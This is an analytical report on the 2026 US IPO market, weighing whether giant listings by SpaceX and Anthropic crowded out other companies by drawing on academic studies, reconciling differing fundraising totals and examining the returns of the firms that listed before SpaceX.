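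Δ*P*ᵢ = −*γ* × *Q* × *σ*ᵢ

where *γ* is how strongly investors dislike risk, *Q* is the size of the new issue, and *σ*ᵢ is the covariance, a measure of how closely share *i* and the new share move together. A share that moves in the opposite direction to the new one should gain.

A company has no share price before it lists, so nobody can measure this covariance in advance. Braun and Larrain used the company's industry instead and estimated from US data how closely each pair of industries moved together. They then sorted up to 17 industries in each country by how closely they moved with the new company's industry and compared their returns during the month of the IPO.

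In the month of the listing, industries whose shares move most closely with the new company's industry did 0.66 percentage points worse than those whose shares move least closely with it. When a transport company listed, for example, construction shares lagged food shares by about half a point because construction moves more closely with transport. There was no reliable difference in the month before or after. If investors had only sold shares to raise cash for the IPO, prices should have recovered once they had rebuilt their cash, but there was no sign of a rebound a month later.

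The whole market fell by an average of 0.3% in these months, too little to distinguish from chance. So the IPOs lowered some prices relative to others, but there was no clear evidence that they lowered the whole market.

As the theory predicts, the effect depended on the size of the IPO. It was clear only for the largest third, where it was about 65% stronger than in the full sample. It was strongest in countries where foreigners could buy few of the shares. In a separate test on 283 IPOs in developed markets, Braun and Larrain found no effect, but they had data on fewer companies there and treated the result only as a check.

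Even the emerging-market figure is small for a company. A company selling $1 billion of shares at prices 0.66% lower would lose $6.6 million, much less than it would normally pay its banks. In the earlier example, the same discount would take about 40 cents off the $60 price and reduce the value of waiting from $51 to $50.80, so the company should still wait.

A weakness of such studies is that companies choose when to list, so something else may be affecting both the IPOs and the other shares. This is less of a problem when a regulator suspends all IPOs at once, as China's has done several times. *Competitive Effects from IPOs* used three of these suspensions and found that listed companies gained most when many companies in their own industry had been waiting to list. Shares that usually moved with the industries in the queue also gained more than others. However, most buyers of mainland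 Chinese shares are local, so they have fewer other places to invest than investors in the US.

Newman and Rierson (2004), cited by Braun and Larrain, studied bonds in a large, open market and found that a very large issue by Deutsche Telekom pushed down the prices of other European telecoms companies' bonds. Prices reacted both when the company announced the issue and when it sold the bonds. Braun and Larrain had no announcement dates for their IPOs, so they could have missed a similar early reaction. If share prices behave like those bond prices, a company that hurries to list after a giant has announced its plans may already be too late to avoid part of the effect.

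### Effects on competitors

A new listing can also hurt other companies by strengthening a competitor. *The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) found that companies' shares fell when a competitor in their industry completed an IPO and rose when one withdrew its IPO. Their business results also worsened after a competitor's completed IPO. A newly listed company has cash to spend, and its banks' willingness to sell its shares may reassure customers.

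Competitors' shares rose after withdrawals, which is useful evidence because a general fall in share prices often causes a withdrawal and would normally hurt competitors too.

But a company may also choose to list just before a downturn in its industry. Spiegel and Tookes (2020), in *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?*, built a model of competition between a few large companies to separate the two explanations. They attributed most of the later changes in competitors' performance to industry trends that had also encouraged the IPO, though in some cases the IPO made the new company a stronger competitor. Simply comparing competitors before and after a listing therefore tends to exaggerate the harm.

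This kind of harm matters less for the August queue than the competition for investors does. None of the seven companies Bloomberg named makes a large AI model, and Nscale would benefit if its customer Anthropic raised more money.

### How often withdrawn IPOs come back

A company that rushes its IPO and fails to complete it may not get another chance. In Lowry and Schwert's data for 1985 to 1997, about 32 companies a month filed for an IPO and six withdrew, or nearly one in five. Dunbar and Foerster, in *Second Time Lucky?* (2008), found that only about 9% of the companies that withdrew later completed an IPO.

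That figure probably overstates the danger of withdrawing. Companies often withdraw because their business is in trouble, and would have struggled to list later anyway. Others find a buyer. The 9% also comes from a period before confidential filing was common, when every withdrawal was public. It doesn't cover companies that move their date without withdrawing their registration. Still, the small share of companies that return to list is a reason for caution about publishing a prospectus in a hurry.

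### What the research predicts for a giant's neighbours

The studies give different predictions for a company that lists shortly before a giant and one that lists shortly after:

| Source | Listing just before | Listing just after |
|---|---|---|
| Pástor and Veronesi | No benefit from being ahead of the giant; many companies list if the market has recently risen | No harm from the giant itself, but fewer companies may be left to list |
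| Altı | Makes sense mainly for companies that need money soon | Cheaper and easier if the giant gets a high price; few companies list if it gets a low one |
| Lowry and Schwert | No clear gain from rushing | More filings in the following months if investors wanted more of the giant's shares than expected |
| Braun and Larrain | The company gets an undisturbed price, but its new shareholders lose a little if its shares move with the giant's | A slightly lower offer price for companies similar to the giant |
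| Hsu, Reed and Rocholl | The share price falls later if the company competes with the giant | A lower valuation for competitors |

The two theories conflict for companies connected with AI. Their shares are the most likely to move with Anthropic's, so on Braun and Larrain's theory they have the most to lose from its listing. But they also learn the most from its price, so on Altı's theory they have the most to gain by waiting. Both effects should be weaker for a restaurant chain. In August, though, the bankers expected companies outside the fashionable industries to suffer most.

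How much weight the emerging-market results deserve depends partly on the size of the largest US IPOs. Google's IPO in 2004 was worth 0.01% of the US stock market, and Braun and Larrain thought that probably no US IPO was large enough to affect other shares. The average emerging-market IPO they studied was worth 0.25% of its local market. If $200 billion was 0.35% of the value of the S&P 500 in 2026, as interactive investor estimated, SpaceX's basic offering was worth about 0.13% of the index and Anthropic's about 0.14%. Each was more than ten times the relative size of Google's and a little over half the emerging-market average, so the argument that US offerings are too small to affect other shares no longer holds.

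The other reason for finding no effect in developed markets still applies, because investors from all over the world can buy US shares and trade them easily. Even among emerging markets, Braun and Larrain found no reliable effect in the third that was most open to foreigners, or in the third with the most trading. US IPOs in 2026 were nearly as large relative to the market as those in emerging markets, but the US market is the world's deepest, and none of their samples combined the two. A price effect between zero and their 0.66 points seems a reasonable guess, perhaps a little more for the companies most like the one making the very large listing.

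Insiders' sales after a giant's IPO could add to the effect. Ofek and Richardson (2000) found that the end of lock-ups, which frees insiders to sell, lowered the prices of recently listed companies' own shares. If such selling also lowers the prices of similar companies' shares, a company that waits until just after a giant's debut could face a second round of selling some months later.

These studies are much less informative about investors' attention. Braun and Larrain measured the prices of shares that were already trading, and those prices don't show when a fund manager refuses to meet a small company. Lowry and Schwert's counts of filings and withdrawals would reflect some of the damage, but they cover whole months of IPOs and do not isolate the effect of one very large sale.

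## How much money US listings raised in 2026

IPOs in the US raised more money in 2026 than in any earlier year, but the published totals differ by tens of billions of dollars. Bloomberg's total of $160.6 billion does not include Anthropic and was not a record when Bloomberg calculated it, although it has circulated as one.

### Where the $160.6 billion came from

The figure comes from a Bloomberg article of 21 August, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026). It covers newly listed companies up to 19 August, three months before Anthropic's IPO. The 2021 total in the same data was $195.2 billion. Bloomberg wrote only that a sale bigger than SpaceX's would easily make 2026 the best year so far.

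The word "record" may have come from a forecast. In February, Goldman Sachs predicted that 120 US IPOs would raise a record $160 billion in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US IPO proceeds to quadruple to record US$160bil in 2026, says Goldman* (2026). The August total is almost the same, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

The article does not explain what Bloomberg counts, but the $160.6 billion almost certainly includes over-allotment shares. Bloomberg used the larger SpaceX total, $86.2 billion, both in this article and in its figures for the first half of the year, as 杨 (2026) reported in *SpaceX领衔，美国上半年股票发售额达2510亿美元，创历史新高*.

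Bloomberg's total also seems to include the $26.5 billion from SK Hynix's July sale of American depositary receipts, certificates that represent foreign shares and trade in the US. A stricter count could leave out the sale because the company's ordinary shares already traded in Seoul. But if Bloomberg had left it out, companies other than SpaceX would have had to raise about $74 billion together, far more than other sources found.

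A blank-cheque company, or SPAC, has no business of its own and lists to raise money to buy a private company. SPACs raised roughly $160 billion in 2021, so Bloomberg's total for that year would have been well over $195.2 billion if it had included them. Bloomberg's worldwide IPO total also excludes them, according to 鲍 in *Anthropic筹备投资者会议，市场最快10月迎来“超级IPO*.

### Why the counts differ

US IPOs raised between $114 billion and $115 billion in the first half of 2026, the easiest period to compare because several sources cover it. Renaissance Capital's *1Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* (2026) and *US IPO Market 2Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) together report 82 IPOs that raised $114.8 billion. Its *US IPO Market 2025 Annual Review* (2025) explains that Renaissance counts companies worth at least $50 million and excludes SPACs and closed-end funds (investment funds whose own shares trade on an exchange).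 The accounting firm PwC counted 65 IPOs that raised $114.1 billion, according to CFO Dive (2026). Renaissance's 17 additional IPOs added only $0.7 billion, so including small companies changes the number of IPOs much more than the amount raised.

Including SPACs makes a bigger difference. The SEC (2026) reported 208 IPOs raising over $137 billion in the same six months, and the advisory firm Stout (2026) reported 186 raising $134.2 billion. Stout counted 104 more IPOs than Renaissance, and its total was $19.4 billion higher, or about $187 million for each extra IPO. Renaissance's figures give the same average for the 138 SPACs that listed in 2025, which is good evidence that Stout included SPACs. The SEC's extra IPOs raised an average of at least $176 million, so it probably included SPACs too.

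Over-allotment shares explain most of the gap between Renaissance's and Bloomberg's totals. Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026) counted $146 billion raised by 8 September, $75 billion of it by SpaceX and $71 billion by other companies. Adding SpaceX's over-allotment shares brings the total to about $157.3 billion, $3.3 billion short of Bloomberg's. Over-allotment shares in other IPOs could easily cover the rest. For Medline, the medical supplies company that held the largest US IPO of 2025, Renaissance gives $6.3 billion and S&P Global gives $7.2 billion, a difference that matches the usual 15% over-allotment.

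According to ION Analytics, US listings had raised $166 billion in 2026 by around early September. Its figure for the same period of 2025, $42 billion, is nearly twice the amount implied by Renaissance's data, so it probably includes SPACs.

The latest US total that includes Anthropic is about $222.6 billion, raised in 106 IPOs by about 19 November. Nasdaq had 64 of these, which raised about $201.8 billion, and the New York Stock Exchange had 42, which raised $20.8 billion, according to a Reuters analysis of data from Dealogic reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026). Anthropic's banks then took up their over-allotment option, which increased its IPO from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If Dealogic had counted only the basic offering,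 the extra $12.2 billion brings the total to about $234.8 billion.

Bloomberg's method would give a higher total than Dealogic's. Adding Anthropic's $93.5 billion to Bloomberg's August figure makes $254.1 billion, without counting other companies that listed after 19 August. The most likely reason for the difference is that Dealogic left out SK Hynix. If Dealogic's total included it, all the companies other than SK Hynix, SpaceX and Anthropic would have raised at most $39.8 billion by November, but by Bloomberg's count they had already raised $47.9 billion by August.

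| Source | Period | Raised | IPOs | What affects the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, in CFO Dive | First half | $114.1 billion | 65 | No SPACs |
| Renaissance Capital | First half | $114.8 billion | 82 | No SPACs, more small companies |
| Stout | First half | $134.2 billion | 186 | Probably includes SPACs |
| SEC | First half | Over $137 billion | 208 | Probably includes SPACs |
| Renaissance Capital | To 8 September | $146 billion | Not given | SpaceX at $75 billion |
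| Bloomberg, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | To 19 August | $160.6 billion | Not given | SpaceX at $86.2 billion |
| ION Analytics | To about early September | $166 billion | Not given | Probably includes SPACs |
| Dealogic, in EconoTimes | To about 19 November | $222.6 billion | 106 | Includes Anthropic, probably not SK Hynix |

PwC counted $227.3 billion raised from 836 listings worldwide, according to Investment Week's *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (6 October 2026). Bloomberg had already counted $227.5 billion worldwide by mid-July. Companies kept listing in the months between, so PwC and Bloomberg must use different definitions.

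### Comparison with 2021, 2025 and the forecasts

Renaissance's total for 2021, the previous record, was $142.4 billion. Axios' *U.S. IPO market poised to break records* (2026) gives a 2026 total of $141.2 billion on 13 July, just after SK Hynix's sale. The total passed the 2021 record later that month, but by Bloomberg's count that record lasted until Anthropic's IPO.

Bloomberg's figure for 2021 is $52.8 billion higher than Renaissance's. Over-allotment options could account for at most about $21 billion of the difference, and the two sources' definitions don't easily explain the rest. Comparisons of 2026 with 2021 should use the same source for both years.

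The number of IPOs was far from a record. Renaissance counted 397 in 2021 and 90 in the first seven months of 2026. Dealogic counted 106 by mid-November, little more than a quarter of Renaissance's 2021 figure. Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026) explained that companies now raise more money privately and wait longer to list, so they are bigger when they do.

There were more substantial IPOs in 2026 than in 2025 but fewer tiny ones, which makes the two years harder to compare. Renaissance counted 202 IPOs in 2025, which raised $44.0 billion in total, but half of them raised $15 million or less, and only 71 raised $100 million or more. In the first quarter of 2026, 22 of 34 IPOs raised that much. The accounting firm EY (2026) counted 62 IPOs above $50 million in the first half of 2026, up from 34 a year earlier.

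Goldman's forecast of $160 billion from 120 IPOs was too low for the money raised and perhaps too high for the number of IPOs. In November, with six weeks of the year left, Dealogic's total was 39% higher than Goldman's forecast for money but 14 IPOs short. In September, Renaissance forecast $275 billion from 200 IPOs for the whole year. Besides Anthropic's basic offering, reaching that amount would have required about $48 billion from other companies in the last four months of the year, more than all US IPOs raised in 2025.

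### How much the giants account for

| Count | SpaceX | Anthropic | SK Hynix | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Capital, to 8 September | $75.0 billion (51%) | Not yet listed | $26.5 billion (18%) | $44.5 billion (30%) |
| Bloomberg, to 19 August | $86.2 billion (54%) | Not yet listed | $26.5 billion (17%) | $47.9 billion (30%) |
| Dealogic, to about 19 November | $75.0 billion (34%) | $81.3 billion (37%) | Probably not counted | $66.3 billion (30%) |

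If Dealogic included SpaceX's extra shares, the last row changes to 39% for SpaceX and 25%, or about $55 billion, for everyone else. Either way, two of the 106 companies raised at least 70% of the money. The largest IPO of 2021, by the electric vehicle maker Rivian, raised $13.7 billion, about 7% of Bloomberg's total for the year.

Excluding SpaceX and SK Hynix, US listings had raised slightly more by 8 September 2026 than all US IPOs did in 2025. That was still far behind the pace of 2021.

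### Why the total cannot settle the argument about crowding out

A very large IPO increases the yearly total unless it reduces what other companies raise by at least as much. Suppose other companies would have raised $80 billion without SpaceX, but raised only $45 billion because of it. With SpaceX's $75 billion, the total would still rise from $80 billion to $120 billion, even though SpaceX had cost the others $35 billion. If they would have raised only $30 billion without SpaceX and raised $45 billion with it, the total would also be $120 billion, but SpaceX would have helped them. Nobody can tell from the total which of these happened, because nobody can observe what other companies would have raised without SpaceX.

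IPO totals also omit other share sales that compete for the same money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion from a share sale in the first half of 2026, almost as much as SpaceX raised, according to 杨. IPO totals exclude this sale because Alphabet was already listed. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies alongside its IPO, though those companies probably wouldn't have spent the money on other IPOs.

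Monthly figures without the giants tell more, because they show whether other companies sold fewer shares around a very large sale. Renaissance's reports allow a rough version for SpaceX, with the average for each month to make the periods comparable:

| Period | IPOs without the giants | Raised | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 34 | $9.9 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Second quarter, without SpaceX | 47 | $29.9 billion | $10.0 billion |
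| July, without SK Hynix | 7 | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 1 August to 8 September | Not given | About $2 billion | About $1.5 billion |

Other companies raised much more in the quarter of SpaceX's IPO and much less afterwards. Much of the increase came in mid-May, about a month before SpaceX's debut, when the year's total jumped from $18 billion to $28 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *IPO Winners & Losers* (2026). The AI chip designer Cerebras accounted for more than half of that jump. The pattern fits the idea that companies hurried to list before SpaceX, leaving few ready to list afterwards. It is less clear that SpaceX took money from the companies that did try to list in July.

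The drop has other possible explanations. Renaissance Capital's *July IPO Market Update* (2026) attributed it to fears about AI spending and the Iran war. Excluding SK Hynix, July had about a third of the ten-year average of 20 IPOs, and they raised 60% of the usual $4.7 billion. But July 2025 was nearly as quiet, and August is normally slow. A fairer test would compare the same months over several years and allow for changes in share prices.

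The year had also started slowly, well before SpaceX listed. Nine companies raised $2.6 billion in January, compared with a ten-year average of ten IPOs and $3.9 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *January IPO Market Update* (2026). Many companies that planned to list that year were waiting for others to go first.

New public filings can give an earlier sign of a rush, but overall they did not surge in the weeks before Bloomberg reported one. Renaissance counted 29 in May, 21 in June, 22 in July and 16 in August. These counts include small companies and leave out confidential filings, so a few large companies could still have been rushing to list.

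For Anthropic, the most useful comparison would be between ordinary IPOs in September and October, in the weeks around its listing, and in early 2027. Subtracting Bloomberg's $47.9 billion for other companies in August from the $55 billion to $66 billion in Dealogic's November data gives a rough estimate of $7 billion to $18 billion for the three months between. Renaissance counted 25 IPOs of at least $100 million between September and November 2025, which raised $13.4 billion. The 2026 estimate is too rough to tell whether that autumn was better or worse.

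The market was already weak before Anthropic published its prospectus. On 21 October, *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?* (Chittum, 2026) suggested that Anthropic's IPO might revive the market, which is nearly the opposite of crowding out other listings.

In mid-November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said some smaller companies were moving their share sales to early 2027 to give investors time to absorb Anthropic's, but that the sales were still viable, EconoTimes reported. If he is right, the money they raise will count toward the 2027 total instead of the 2026 one. A strong first quarter of 2027 would suggest that Anthropic's listing had delayed these sales rather than prevented them.

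## Share returns of the 14 companies that listed before SpaceX

The August rush had a precedent in the spring, when 14 sizeable companies listed in the US in the month before SpaceX's debut on 12 June. By the end of August, their shares had lost a weighted average of 9.5%. Bloomberg concluded, in an article reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, that the "hurried entries haven't paid off". That conclusion applies to investors, since the companies had already been paid at the offer price.

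### Which companies were in the group

Bloomberg's article did not name the 14, but weekly records of new listings identify nearly all of them. Between 11 May and 12 June, Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* listed 15 IPOs of at least $100 million, leaving out SpaceX and the blank-cheque companies:

| Week of | Company and business | Raised | Offer price against middle of range | First-day return | Return at end of week |
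|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Cerebras Systems, AI chips | $5.55 billion | +54% | +68% | +51% |
| 11 May | Fervo Energy, geothermal power | $1.89 billion | +20% | +35% | +52% |
| 11 May | Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, data-centre property | $1.75 billion | 0% | −1% | +1% |
| 11 May | GMR Solutions, emergency medical services | $479 million | −36% | −7% | −11% |
| 11 May | EagleRock Land, oil land | $320 million | 0% | +18% | +16% |
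| 18 May | Lincoln International, investment banking | $421 million | +5% | +13% | +20% |
| 1 June | INNIO, gas engines | $2.43 billion | +6% | +23% | +19% |
| 1 June | Quantinuum, quantum computers | $1.68 billion | +26% | +1% | −6% |
| 1 June | Applied Aerospace & Defense, aircraft and space parts | $650 million | +3% | −5% | −12% |
| 1 June | Liftoff Mobile, advertising software | $437 million | +10% | +24% | +17% |
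| 1 June | Sunshine Silver, mining | $270 million | −10% | +27% | +4% |
| 8 June | Parabilis Medicines, cancer drugs | $670 million | +11% | +58% | +36% |
| 8 June | ERock, gas generators | $600 million | 0% | −13% | −21% |
| 8 June | WhiteHawk Minerals, gas royalties | $200 million | 0% | 0% | +5% |
| 8 June | Forbright, digital bank | $142 million | −5% | +1% | 0% |

The next-largest IPO raised only $23 million, so the list hardly depends on what Bloomberg meant by "sizeable". Bloomberg must have left out one of the 15. That may have been Forbright, the smallest. 杨 notes that Bloomberg's totals for share sales exclude some investment vehicles, so it could also be the Blackstone trust, a newly formed company that had yet to buy most of its data centres.

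Bloomberg's count of 14 almost certainly includes Quantinuum, which listed well inside the month. Cerebras and Fervo are less clear because they listed right at its start, in the week of 11 May. Excluding that week would leave only ten companies, so Bloomberg must have counted at least four of the week's five to reach 14. At most one of Cerebras and Fervo can therefore be missing, and probably neither is.

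S&P Global gives larger amounts for both, $6.4 billion for Cerebras and $2.2 billion for Fervo, because it includes the over-allotment shares. Including these shares barely changes the group's average, since most companies give their banks the same 15% option.

### How one company can turn the average negative

CFi.CN's *Anthropic巨额IPO阴影笼罩 其他公司上市窗口被压缩* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg article, called the 9.5% an average loss but omitted the word "weighted". Readers could take this to mean that the typical company lost about that much, which may not be true.

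Suppose ten companies list. One raises $5.5 billion and its shares fall 30%. The other nine raise $500 million each and their shares rise 10%. The simple average return is a gain of 6%, but investors have lost $1.65 billion on the large company and gained only $450 million on the rest. The weighted return is a loss of 12% on the $10 billion they put in.

Cerebras raised about 32% of the group's money, so every ten-point change in its return moves the weighted average by about three points. This initially lifted the weighted average, which was 25% at the end of each company's first week, compared with a simple average of 11%. Cerebras accounted for almost two-thirds of the weighted gain.

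杨 reported that by late June Cerebras was trading near its offer price again. That alone would have cut the group's gain from 25% to 9%. If the other shares had not moved, Cerebras would have had to fall to 58% below its offer price to bring the group to −9.5%. It is more likely that shares in several of the other large companies had also fallen.

### The offer price and the first day's close

Most people have to buy in the market rather than at the offer price. The 15 companies sold $17.5 billion of shares at their offer prices, and those shares were worth $23.0 billion, or 32% more, at the close of each company's first day of trading.

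| If the 9.5% loss starts from | Value at the end of August | Result for IPO investors | Result for buyers at the first close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $15.8 billion | −9.5% | −31% |
| First day's close | $20.8 billion | +19% | −9.5% |

Bloomberg's article does not give the starting point for the returns, but it is much more likely to be the offer price than the first close. According to 杨, SpaceX was up by less than 5% in the same data, which puts its shares below $142 if counted from the $135 offer price. Counting from the first close of about $161 would allow a price of up to about $169, which seems unlikely for a stock that was still recovering from a steep fall in July. So people who bought the group's shares on the open market probably lost around 30%, much of it on Cerebras. The starting point makes almost no difference for Quantinuum, which rose only 1% on its first day.

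### Comparing the loss with other returns

| Group or index | Return | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-SpaceX group | −9.5% | Probably each offer price |
| 16 IPOs that raised $1 billion or more in 2026 | +4.2% | Probably each offer price |
| All US IPOs of 2026 | +5.6% | Probably each offer price |
| S&P 500 | +13% | 1 January |
| Renaissance IPO Index, 8 September | +15.0% | 1 January |
| Nasdaq-100 | +17% | 1 January |

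The group trailed the S&P 500's gain since January by more than 22 points, but the index made most of that gain before the companies listed, when investors could not yet buy their shares. S&P Global (2026) avoids this mismatch by pairing each IPO with a purchase of the S&P 500 on the same day. By that method, the US IPOs of 2025 returned 10.7% and the index 8.2%.

Renaissance Capital's weekly S&P 500 figures allow a rough comparison between the pre-SpaceX group and the index. The index was up 10.0% for the year on 14 May and 11.4% on 4 June. Money put into it in the weeks when these companies listed, in the same proportions, would have earned only about 2.5% by the end of August. The group's actual shortfall against the index was therefore about 12 percentage points.

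The 5.6% average gain for all US IPOs is a poor guide to an ordinary listing, because SpaceX and SK Hynix account for about 70% of the money raised. SpaceX was up by less than 5%, and SK Hynix was up 3.4% in late August, according to Renaissance Capital's *Recently Priced IPOs*. The other companies together must therefore have gained about 8%. Those companies include the pre-SpaceX group, which had a loss, so the remaining IPOs of the year must have gained roughly 20%. That estimate is very sensitive to SK Hynix's share price, which fell 5.7% on the day of the late August reading. If SK Hynix's gain had been ten points higher at the end of August, the estimate would drop to about 10%.

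Large IPOs usually lag the S&P 500. Reuters' *SpaceX debut draws a crowd* (2026) examined the 50 companies with the highest valuations at their IPOs in the past five years. For about three-quarters of them, investors would have done better with an S&P 500 fund.

The Renaissance IPO Index was up 15.0% for the year about a week after Bloomberg reported that the year's IPOs were up only 5.6%, but the two figures measure different things. The index includes companies for some years after they list and gives more weight to those with a higher market value. In June, the largest holdings of the fund that tracks it included the chip designers Arm Holdings and Astera Labs, which both listed before 2026. The 15.0% is also measured from 1 January, so it includes gains from before any of the 14 had listed.

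Renaissance Capital reported that the index was up 24.6% for the year on 4 June but only 15.0% on 8 September. An investor who bought it on 4 June, the week INNIO and Quantinuum listed, would have lost almost 8% by 8 September. An investor who bought it over the same weeks and in the same proportions as the group's IPOs would have lost about 1%. By this comparison, the group did about nine percentage points worse than other recently listed companies.

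### SpaceX's own shares

SpaceX itself was not hurrying to get ahead of a larger IPO, but its shares were at least as volatile:

| Date | Share price | Against the $135 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, opening | $150 | +11% |
| 12 June, close | About $161 | +19% |
| 16 June, peak | About $202 | +49% |
| Late July | $108 | −20% |
| End of August | Below $142 | Up less than 5% |
| Early October | Above $160 | At least +19% |

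ION Analytics' *SpaceX’s share price woes dampen IPO outlook for 2H26* (2026) gives the peak, and DealRoom's *Upcoming and Recent IPOs in 2026* (2026) gives its date and the prices for late July and October. At the end of August, investors who had received shares in the IPO had a small gain, while those who had bought at the first day's close had lost at least about 12%. Private individuals received about 20% of the shares instead of the expected 30%, according to Renaissance Capital, so more of them had to buy in the market.

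In late July, ION Analytics warned that the worst might still be to come for many investors in SpaceX's IPO. On 6 August, insiders would be free to sell about 20% of the company, several times as much as SpaceX had sold in the IPO. According to DealRoom, two such dates passed with little selling, and the shares recovered after Starship reached orbit. The expectation that insiders would sell had apparently hurt the price more than their actual sales did.

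The recovery in SpaceX's share price did little to help the companies waiting to list. The shares were back above $160 by early October, when the autumn IPO season was slowing, so a weak SpaceX share price cannot have been the main obstacle to new listings by then.

### Whether haste caused the loss

Some of these companies probably did hurry. In late May, Renaissance Capital described issuers racing to price their IPOs before SpaceX took investors' attention. Seven were due in the first week of June, which would have tied the busiest week since 2021 for IPOs of at least $100 million, according to its *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2026). The timing had other causes too. Renaissance Capital recorded no ordinary IPOs in the week of Memorial Day, which pushed listings into June. In its *May IPO Market Update* (2026), it attributed the full calendar to strong returns and a solid pipeline,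 and said more issuers were waiting until SpaceX had finished.

First-week returns give no sign that listing quickly hurt share prices, though one week is a short test. INNIO, Sunshine Silver and Parabilis each took only about three weeks from public filing to IPO, close to the minimum, and all three ended the first week above their offer prices. The four companies whose shares had fallen by then, GMR, Quantinuum, Applied Aerospace and ERock, had all filed before 11 May. Liftoff had months to prepare because it had tried to list in the winter and postponed in February when software shares fell.

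There is also little sign that SpaceX's sale pushed down the prices of other new shares. Between 4 and 11 June, while SpaceX was collecting orders, the Renaissance IPO Index fell 2.8% and the S&P 500 fell 2.5%. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is small, like the effects in the academic studies of emerging markets.

The group's industries are a better explanation. Cerebras, Fervo, INNIO, ERock and the Blackstone trust, which together raised about 70% of the group's money, all depended heavily on spending on AI data centres or the power to run them. During the summer, investors began to doubt that spending. ION Analytics reported worries about high valuations, the cost of data centres and cheap Chinese AI models. Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance Capital later told ION Analytics that July "took so much of the wind out of the sails" after a strong second quarter.

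The companies had also sold their shares when investors were paying unusually high prices. The Renaissance IPO Index rose 17% in May, more than three times as much as the S&P 500. Cerebras sold its shares at 54% above the middle of its price range, Quantinuum at 26% above and Fervo at 20% above. Buyers who pay that much can lose more when investors become less optimistic, whether or not the company rushed to list.

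New shares followed much the same pattern in the summer of 2025, when there was no giant IPO. Bloomberg Law's *US IPO Firms Lag Behind Industry Peers After Day-One Pops Fade* (2025) reported research by the firm Trivariate, which measured returns from the second day of trading and compared them with those of other companies in the same sector. New shares did well from late April to the end of June, then dropped sharply in July and August.

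Chance could account for much of the gap as well. A weighted average that leans heavily on one company is less steady than its number of companies suggests. The usual correction is

*n* = 1 / Σ*w*ᵢ²

where *w*ᵢ is each company's share of the money raised. For these 15 companies *n* is about 6, so their weighted average is about as reliable as a simple average of six shares. Among comparable companies that listed later in the summer, individual returns had a standard deviation of about 42 points. An average of six such shares would typically miss its long-run value by about 17 points through luck alone, more than the 12-point shortfall against the S&P 500. Shares in larger companies usually swing less. But even if theirs swung only half as much, the margin would be about eight points, and a shortfall of 12 would not be very unusual. Shares in the same industry also tend to fall together, which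 makes the average less reliable still.

### Companies that listed later

A proper test of whether haste affected returns would compare these companies with others of similar size in the same industries that listed in the same market without hurrying. Such companies are nearly impossible to find for May and early June, because every company that listed then did so before SpaceX. The next best test is to compare each company's returns with those of listed companies in its industry from the same day, as Trivariate did, and then with those of similar companies that waited.

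Renaissance Capital's list allows a rough version of the second comparison. Between 30 June and 18 August, 15 companies other than SK Hynix raised at least $100 million each. In late August their weighted average gain was 20%, about 30 percentage points better than the pre-SpaceX group.

The large apparent benefit of waiting shrinks when the companies are split by industry. The six drug developers among the later listings had gained 44%, while the earlier group contained only one, Parabilis. The other nine later companies were up 13%, entirely because of Bending Spoons, an Italian company that buys and runs online businesses such as AOL. The remaining eight were flat on average, and two of them, Csquare (data centres) and Standard Nuclear (nuclear power), were below their offer prices. That leaves a gap of roughly ten points between the two groups, and some of the later companies listed after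 prices had already fallen.

Later IPOs did no better than the pre-SpaceX group. Eleven companies raised at least $100 million between 15 September and 29 October, and in November a later edition of Renaissance Capital's *Recently Priced IPOs* showed them down by a weighted average of 9.4%, compared with 9.5% for the pre-SpaceX group. The similarity is largely a coincidence. Eight of the 11 were drug developers, and the three that listed closest to Anthropic's debut were up 33% as a group because one of them, Lycia Therapeutics, had gained 69%.

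### What the companies gained

The timing looks better for the companies that listed before SpaceX than for the investors who bought their shares. If the shares were 9.5% below the offer price at the end of August, selling the same number at that market price would have raised about $1.7 billion less across the group. New investors usually expect a discount to the market price, so the difference would probably have been larger.

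Some companies could have raised more in May. Cerebras shares rose 68% on their first day, a gain of about $3.8 billion for the investors who bought shares in the IPO. But a month later the shares were back near the offer price, so Cerebras had sold at about the price the market settled on by late June. Its founders, staff and early backers benefited less from the timing if a normal lock-up kept them from selling while the price fell.

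## Company records: Aggreko, Oura, CoVolt and Inspire Brands

The companies that listed before SpaceX completed their sales, but Oura stopped within hours of setting its offer price, and Aggreko was still waiting in late November. The outcomes for CoVolt and Inspire Brands are less clear, but there is no record of either listing before Anthropic. So none of the four has a known offer price, first-day return or December share price. Their records are useful for the dates, the proposed terms and the reasons people gave for the delays.

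| Company | Prospectus public | Expected size of IPO | Price range | Last clear news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggreko | 24 August | About $1.5 billion | None by 25 November | Still planning to list in late November |
| CoVolt Power | 21 August | About $200 million | None in August | Public filing in August |
| Oura Health | Early September | $2.0 billion to $2.2 billion | $40 to $44 | Postponed on 29 September |
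| Inspire Brands | Not by 31 August | About $2 billion | None in August | Considering dates from before the election to early 2027 |

### Aggreko

Aggreko rents out generators and heating and cooling equipment for use at factories, data centres and large events, and after natural disasters. The Glasgow company has about 8,000 staff and more than 14,000 customers, and its revenue in 2025 was $3.4 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *UK-based power equipment and services provider Aggreko files* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it made a net profit of $80 million on revenue of $1.92 billion, after a loss of $189 million a year earlier, Bloomberg reported.

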